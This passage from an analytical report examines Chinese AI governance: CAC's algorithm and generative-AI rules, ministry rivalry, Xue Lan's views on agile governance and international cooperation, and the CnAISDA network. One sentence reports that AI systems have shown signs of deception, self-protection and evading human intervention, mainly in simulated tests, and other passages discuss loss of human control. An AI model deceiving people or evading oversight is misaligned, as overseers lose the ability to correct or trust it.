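The Governance Principles of 2019 came early enough to have influenced the switch-off option, but the resemblance is slight. The closest passage is a call for better ways to revoke permission to use personal data. This is related to switching off a feed, since personalised recommendations use personal data, but a company could offer one without the other. The switch-off option most likely developed from CAC's own work. In December 2019, CAC issued rules that required platforms to respect users' "right to make selections", without explaining what that meant. Around the same time, a technical committee that the industry alliance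 had set up at CAC's request drafted a pledge to respect users' right to choose.

Dates can also wrongly suggest that a rule came from the committee. Between the August draft and the final version, CAC added a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic or unfair competition. Sheehan attributes the addition to the market regulator, China's main antitrust authority, which had joined as a signatory in the same period and was in the middle of a campaign against the big platforms. That is a much better explanation than committee influence, even though Article 14 of the Ethical Norms, published between the two versions, contains a similar ban.

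#### Generative AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China alone issued the draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, in response to ChatGPT. The Ministry of Science and Technology was one of the seven bodies that signed the final version that July, so it had a say by then, but it is unknown whether the committee played any part.

The requirements soon became far more precise than anything the committee had written. A draft standard of October 2023 limited objectionable material to less than 4 per cent of each training dataset and required models to give acceptable answers to more than 90 per cent of sensitive prompts.

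### Competition between the ministries

In January 2022 Sheehan described three approaches to governing AI in China. CAC wrote binding rules for online algorithms, CAICT developed tests and certificates, and MOST relied on ethical principles and internal review. He judged MOST's approach the lightest, because companies and researchers were supposed to supervise themselves. He thought CAC was clearly in the strongest position and that MOST's approach did not suit a government that was intervening more and more in technology.

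The 2026 measures change part of that judgement, because ethics review for AI now has deadlines, a national register, annual reports and possible penalties, and is no longer just advice. But in most cases the first reviewer is still a committee inside the organisation that wants the project approved. It may be reluctant to stop a product its employer has spent years developing, even though the measures require it to work independently.

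MOST also shares control of the approach it started. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), from a European standards project in China, lists MOST first among the issuing bodies and credits it with overall coordination. Article 29 of the measures puts MOST in charge of guiding the supervision of science and technology ethics nationwide, but it makes MIIT responsible for AI ethics. Article 36 has MIIT interpret the measures together with other departments, and the document number is also MIIT's. The committee has no role in the measures.

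CAC's position looks secure too. Under Article 26, a project may skip the second review, by experts, if it must already be registered or approved under the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, as long as that process covers ethics. CAC's algorithm register is for services that can influence or mobilise public opinion, and that ability is also one of the three grounds for expert review. Many chatbots and news feeds could therefore avoid expert review. For generative AI, Sheehan found that regulators were already treating registration more like a licence, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe.

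A national AI law could still rearrange these powers. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would start preparing a draft for the legislature, and Chinese scholars expected the law to build on the existing regulations. China had not passed such a law by late 2026.

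## What Xue Lan has argued and built since

Since the Ethical Norms came out in 2021, Xue Lan has done most of his visible work on AI at Tsinghua University, where he heads the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), a policy research centre. In 2026 he set out his views in party newspapers, on television, at conferences and to a United States senator. He seldom mentioned the committee, but he often brought up agile governance, the last of its eight principles.

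### Agile governance

The committee had given agile governance only a few sentences. Xue explained it more fully in April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders asked him how China regulates AI. According to the transcript in I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), he meant three things:

- Regulators should act quickly, accept that the first version of a rule will have holes, and update it later.
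- Governments and companies should stop playing "cat and mouse" and work on the risks together.
- Officials should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, except when there is a clear danger to the public interest.

Xue combined this with "adaptive governance", which means learning by doing instead of writing one comprehensive AI law. In his account, China began with governance principles, then passed laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and then wrote rules for new technologies such as generative AI. This order isn't quite accurate, since the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, two years before the committee's principles.

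At the China Development Forum in March 2026, Xue discussed AI agents, programs that carry out complex tasks on their own. According to 中国发展研究基金会, he cited an assessment that found security problems in 36.8 per cent of 3,984 add-on "skills" for OpenClaw, a popular agent tool. He wanted regulators to focus less on the content a system produces and more on its actions. He also said developers should restrict an agent's permissions and monitor it throughout, so that people can check what it does, step in and trace its actions afterwards.

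Correcting rules later works well when the damage is reversible. CAC can amend a clumsy labelling rule the next year, but nobody may be able to undo a loss of control over an advanced AI system. Xue seems to accept this, since he wants firmer limits for the worst risks. In Yicai's television dialogue *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* (2026) that August, he suggested technical red lines similar to the international rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, but he did not specify where a developer would have to stop.

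### Development and risk

Xue argues for governance partly on the grounds that it helps AI develop. Asked about the launch of the Ethical Norms in 2021, he compared innovation and governance to two wheels that move AI forward together. He argued that if developers ignore small problems, these can build up until all of society opposes the technology and it can't develop further.

He made a related argument in a July 2026 speech, translated in Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026). Cars changed society only once there were roads, petrol stations, insurance and driving licences, and Xue thinks AI still lacks most of its equivalents. California officials once told him that driverless lorries were technically ready for long motorway journeys, but that they expected slow adoption because drivers' unions were opposed. He therefore sees rules on liability, auditing and data as part of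 what makes AI usable. In a television interview on 15 July, just before the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he described the event as a place to share experience of managing risks and for Chinese companies to find foreign partners.

He has also become quite explicit about the dangers of AI. In a late-July People's Daily interview, translated by Pekingnology (2026), he divided the risks into malicious use or misuse, loss of control, and wider effects on society, and called loss of control the most concerning. He said humanity must keep ultimate control of AI systems and avoid a stage where AI improves itself without human engineers. Xue and Chen (2026), in *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods*, add that AI systems have shown signs of deception, self-protection and evading human intervention, though mainly in simulated tests.

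It is harder to tell how much development Xue would give up for safety. He and Chen call governance and innovation "mutually reinforcing", which doesn't address cases where the two conflict. In the July interview, he said that more and more people in the industry were asking whether to pause. When the interviewer asked if a pause could work, he described the danger of self-improvement but did not answer.

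### What he wants from international bodies

On 27 April 2026, People's Daily printed a discussion between Xue and two scholars of international relations. *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*, published by Tracking People's Daily, gives most of it in English. Xue argued that countries reached agreement on climate change in a friendlier period, whereas AI arrived during great-power rivalry. The UN, the OECD and national governments all produce rules, creating a "maze" that is expensive to follow. He wanted the UN to be the main channel and countries to build a shared system for testing AI risks.

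His essay of 8 October 2026, *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇*, has a more detailed plan. The UN has legitimacy but is slow to put decisions into practice, the AI summits set agendas but bind nobody, and industry self-regulation lacks public accountability. Xue would divide the work:

- The UN would concentrate on helping countries build their AI capacity.
- Standards bodies and research institutes would handle technical standards and safety tests.
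- The great powers would discuss the most sensitive matters directly or in small groups.

He warned that without rules for passing results from one level to another, this would only increase the fragmentation. For example, it is unclear how a UN process would recognise a test designed by a standards body.

Xue had high hopes for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body launched in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Eight more countries had joined by October. He suggested that it start with training in open-source models and a way for countries to compare and accept each other's safety test results. He expected an early priority for China and the United States to be a system for notifying each other of risks from the most advanced models. These are sensible places to start, because governments can exchange test results without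 first settling who leads in AI.

The essay is much more one-sided about who is to blame. It accuses leading technological powers, clearly meaning the United States, of using the language of governance to disguise a technology blockade, and it presents China as filling the gap. In the April discussion, Xue had likewise blamed "a few countries" for cutting others off. Two days later in Washington, he blamed geopolitics in general. His proposals for joint safety standards and emergency procedures hardly changed between the two audiences, which suggests he is serious about them.

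### Statements on severe risks

Xue had been working on extreme AI risks for some time before 2026. He signed two of the first three statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment. The statements warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence if people misused it or lost control of it.

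In May 2024 the journal Science published an article on managing extreme AI risks that Xue co-wrote. It warned of large-scale misuse and of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Another co-author was the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who is also at Tsinghua and has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in the field.

Xue also led the drafting of a 2024 paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good. A public good, such as a lighthouse, benefits people whether or not they pay for it, and one person's use does not reduce what is available to others. Countries therefore tend to spend too little on such goods and wait for others to provide them. On this view, a country that finds a reliable way to keep AI under control should share it, and other countries should help pay for the research.

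The term has since broadened. In their August 2026 article, Xue and Chen also count open-source models, WAICO and 5,000 training places for developing countries as public goods, following a speech by Xi Jinping. After the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that November, an interview with Xue was headlined *AI治理是全球公共产品* ("AI governance is a global public good"; 21st Century Business Herald, 2026). Much of this is ordinary foreign aid or diplomacy, and the original argument about safety research was narrower and stronger.

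Singer and colleagues trace the first significant appearance of catastrophic risk in Chinese policy to the human-control article of the Ethical Norms. The eighth Governance Principle, which has a line on more advanced AI, came two years earlier and may be a better starting point.

### The Capitol Hill meeting

Xue's exchange with Sanders was part of a public panel in the US Capitol on the evening of 29 April 2026 (30 April in Beijing). Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat from AI* (2026) reports that the panel lasted about 75 minutes. The other speakers were Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and Zeng Yi, another member of the committee. Xue and Zeng joined online.

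Sanders asked whether the world had come together on AI as it had on nuclear war and pandemics. Xue answered that it had tried, but "not enough and not very effective". He said this was because people are uncertain about the risks, technology changes faster than governance, and geopolitics keeps the main AI countries apart. He urged the United States and China to cooperate on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols.

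He also called the idea of a US-China race inaccurate, because a breakthrough could put companies from other countries in the lead. This is possible, but his October essay describes the United States and China as the only two countries with the full range of AI technology. Policymakers in either country could reasonably call that a race.

The panel attracted attention but little visible political support. Responsible Statecraft called Sanders the only prominent politician seeking serious international cooperation on the risk. It found the scientists' language apocalyptic and quoted Krueger comparing creating superintelligence to summoning an alien species. A week later, according to Pekingnology, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering putting AI on the agenda of a coming summit. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at the summit to hold official talks on AI,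 but there is no evidence that the panel contributed to the agreement.

### CnAISDA

Xue also helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It launched in February 2025 alongside an international AI summit in Paris. His institute co-hosted the launch, and he was listed as a speaker. Singer and colleagues name him among the notable figures behind the association, together with Yao, Zeng and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. It is not known who, if anyone, leads the association.

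CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, two bodies under MIIT

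Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English at launch. This fits its main purpose of representing China in discussions with foreign institutes. When ten members formed an international network of safety institutes in November 2024, China was not among them and had no official institute to send.

The British institute, by contrast, started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, and tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. CnAISDA had no visible staff or budget of its own in 2025 and did not test models, although some of its members do, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Geopolitechs therefore considers it a loose network rather than a real organisation, and suspects that China had not decided who should lead on AI safety. Singer and colleagues see an advantage in this arrangement, because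 the government did not have to choose between rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai.

At the launch, CnAISDA circulated a proposal whose English and Chinese versions differ slightly. The English version calls on scientists and governments to set "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls only for early warning (预警). The English version is more demanding because setting a threshold requires specifying how much danger is unacceptable.

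#### Influence on China's leaders

Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA's founders may be influencing the leadership. Xue advises the State Council, and Yao has received a public letter of praise from Xi. In April 2025, two months after CnAISDA's launch, the party's Politburo held only its second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response.

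They also caution that the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to have a voice abroad, that its exact relationship with the association is unclear, and that economic growth remains the priority at home. The timing is also weak evidence of CnAISDA's influence. The party leadership had already set the goal of a supervision system for AI safety in July 2024, before CnAISDA existed, and the Ethical Norms had called for early warning and emergency plans in 2021. Xue and his colleagues may well have helped spread these ideas, but probably as individual advisers over several years, with CnAISDA adding little.

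Singer and colleagues suggested the July 2025 World AI Conference as an early test of CnAISDA's influence in China. There, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the association reissued voluntary safety commitments that Chinese companies had first made through CAICT. The new version put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and the risks of advanced AI. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, had signed the first version but was not among the signatories of the second.

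Little else about CnAISDA's work since then seems to be public. In his October 2026 essay, Xue complains that safety institutes have divided into blocs and that the international network is not inclusive, but he never mentions CnAISDA. He assigns the next steps on shared testing to WAICO. He may just have been promoting the newer body, but nothing in the essay suggests that CnAISDA had become central to his plans.

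### Where other committee members went

Several other members of the 2019 committee now hold prominent posts in AI safety or research. Zhou Bowen, then an executive at JD.com, went on to head Shanghai AI Laboratory. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* counts him and Huang Tiejun, head of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, among the Chinese scientists most vocal on safety. Zeng Yi directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models, and has served on a UN advisory body on AI. His employer, the Institute of Automation, is part of CnAISDA, but the Beijing institute he directs is not.

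The committee most likely chose these people because they already had standing. Xue was already advising on national AI development, Zhou came from a senior job in industry, and Zeng led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles in spring 2019. Yao and Fu were not on the 2019 list but were at least as prominent as Xue in creating CnAISDA, so membership was not necessary for a leading role later.

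The committee did give Xue a useful title. Broadband Breakfast introduced him as chair of China's national AI governance expert committee, and the Shanghai broadcaster behind the July interview called him a core designer of the country's AI ethics norms and governance principles. The title probably made him look closer to the government than his academic posts alone would have, especially to foreign audiences.
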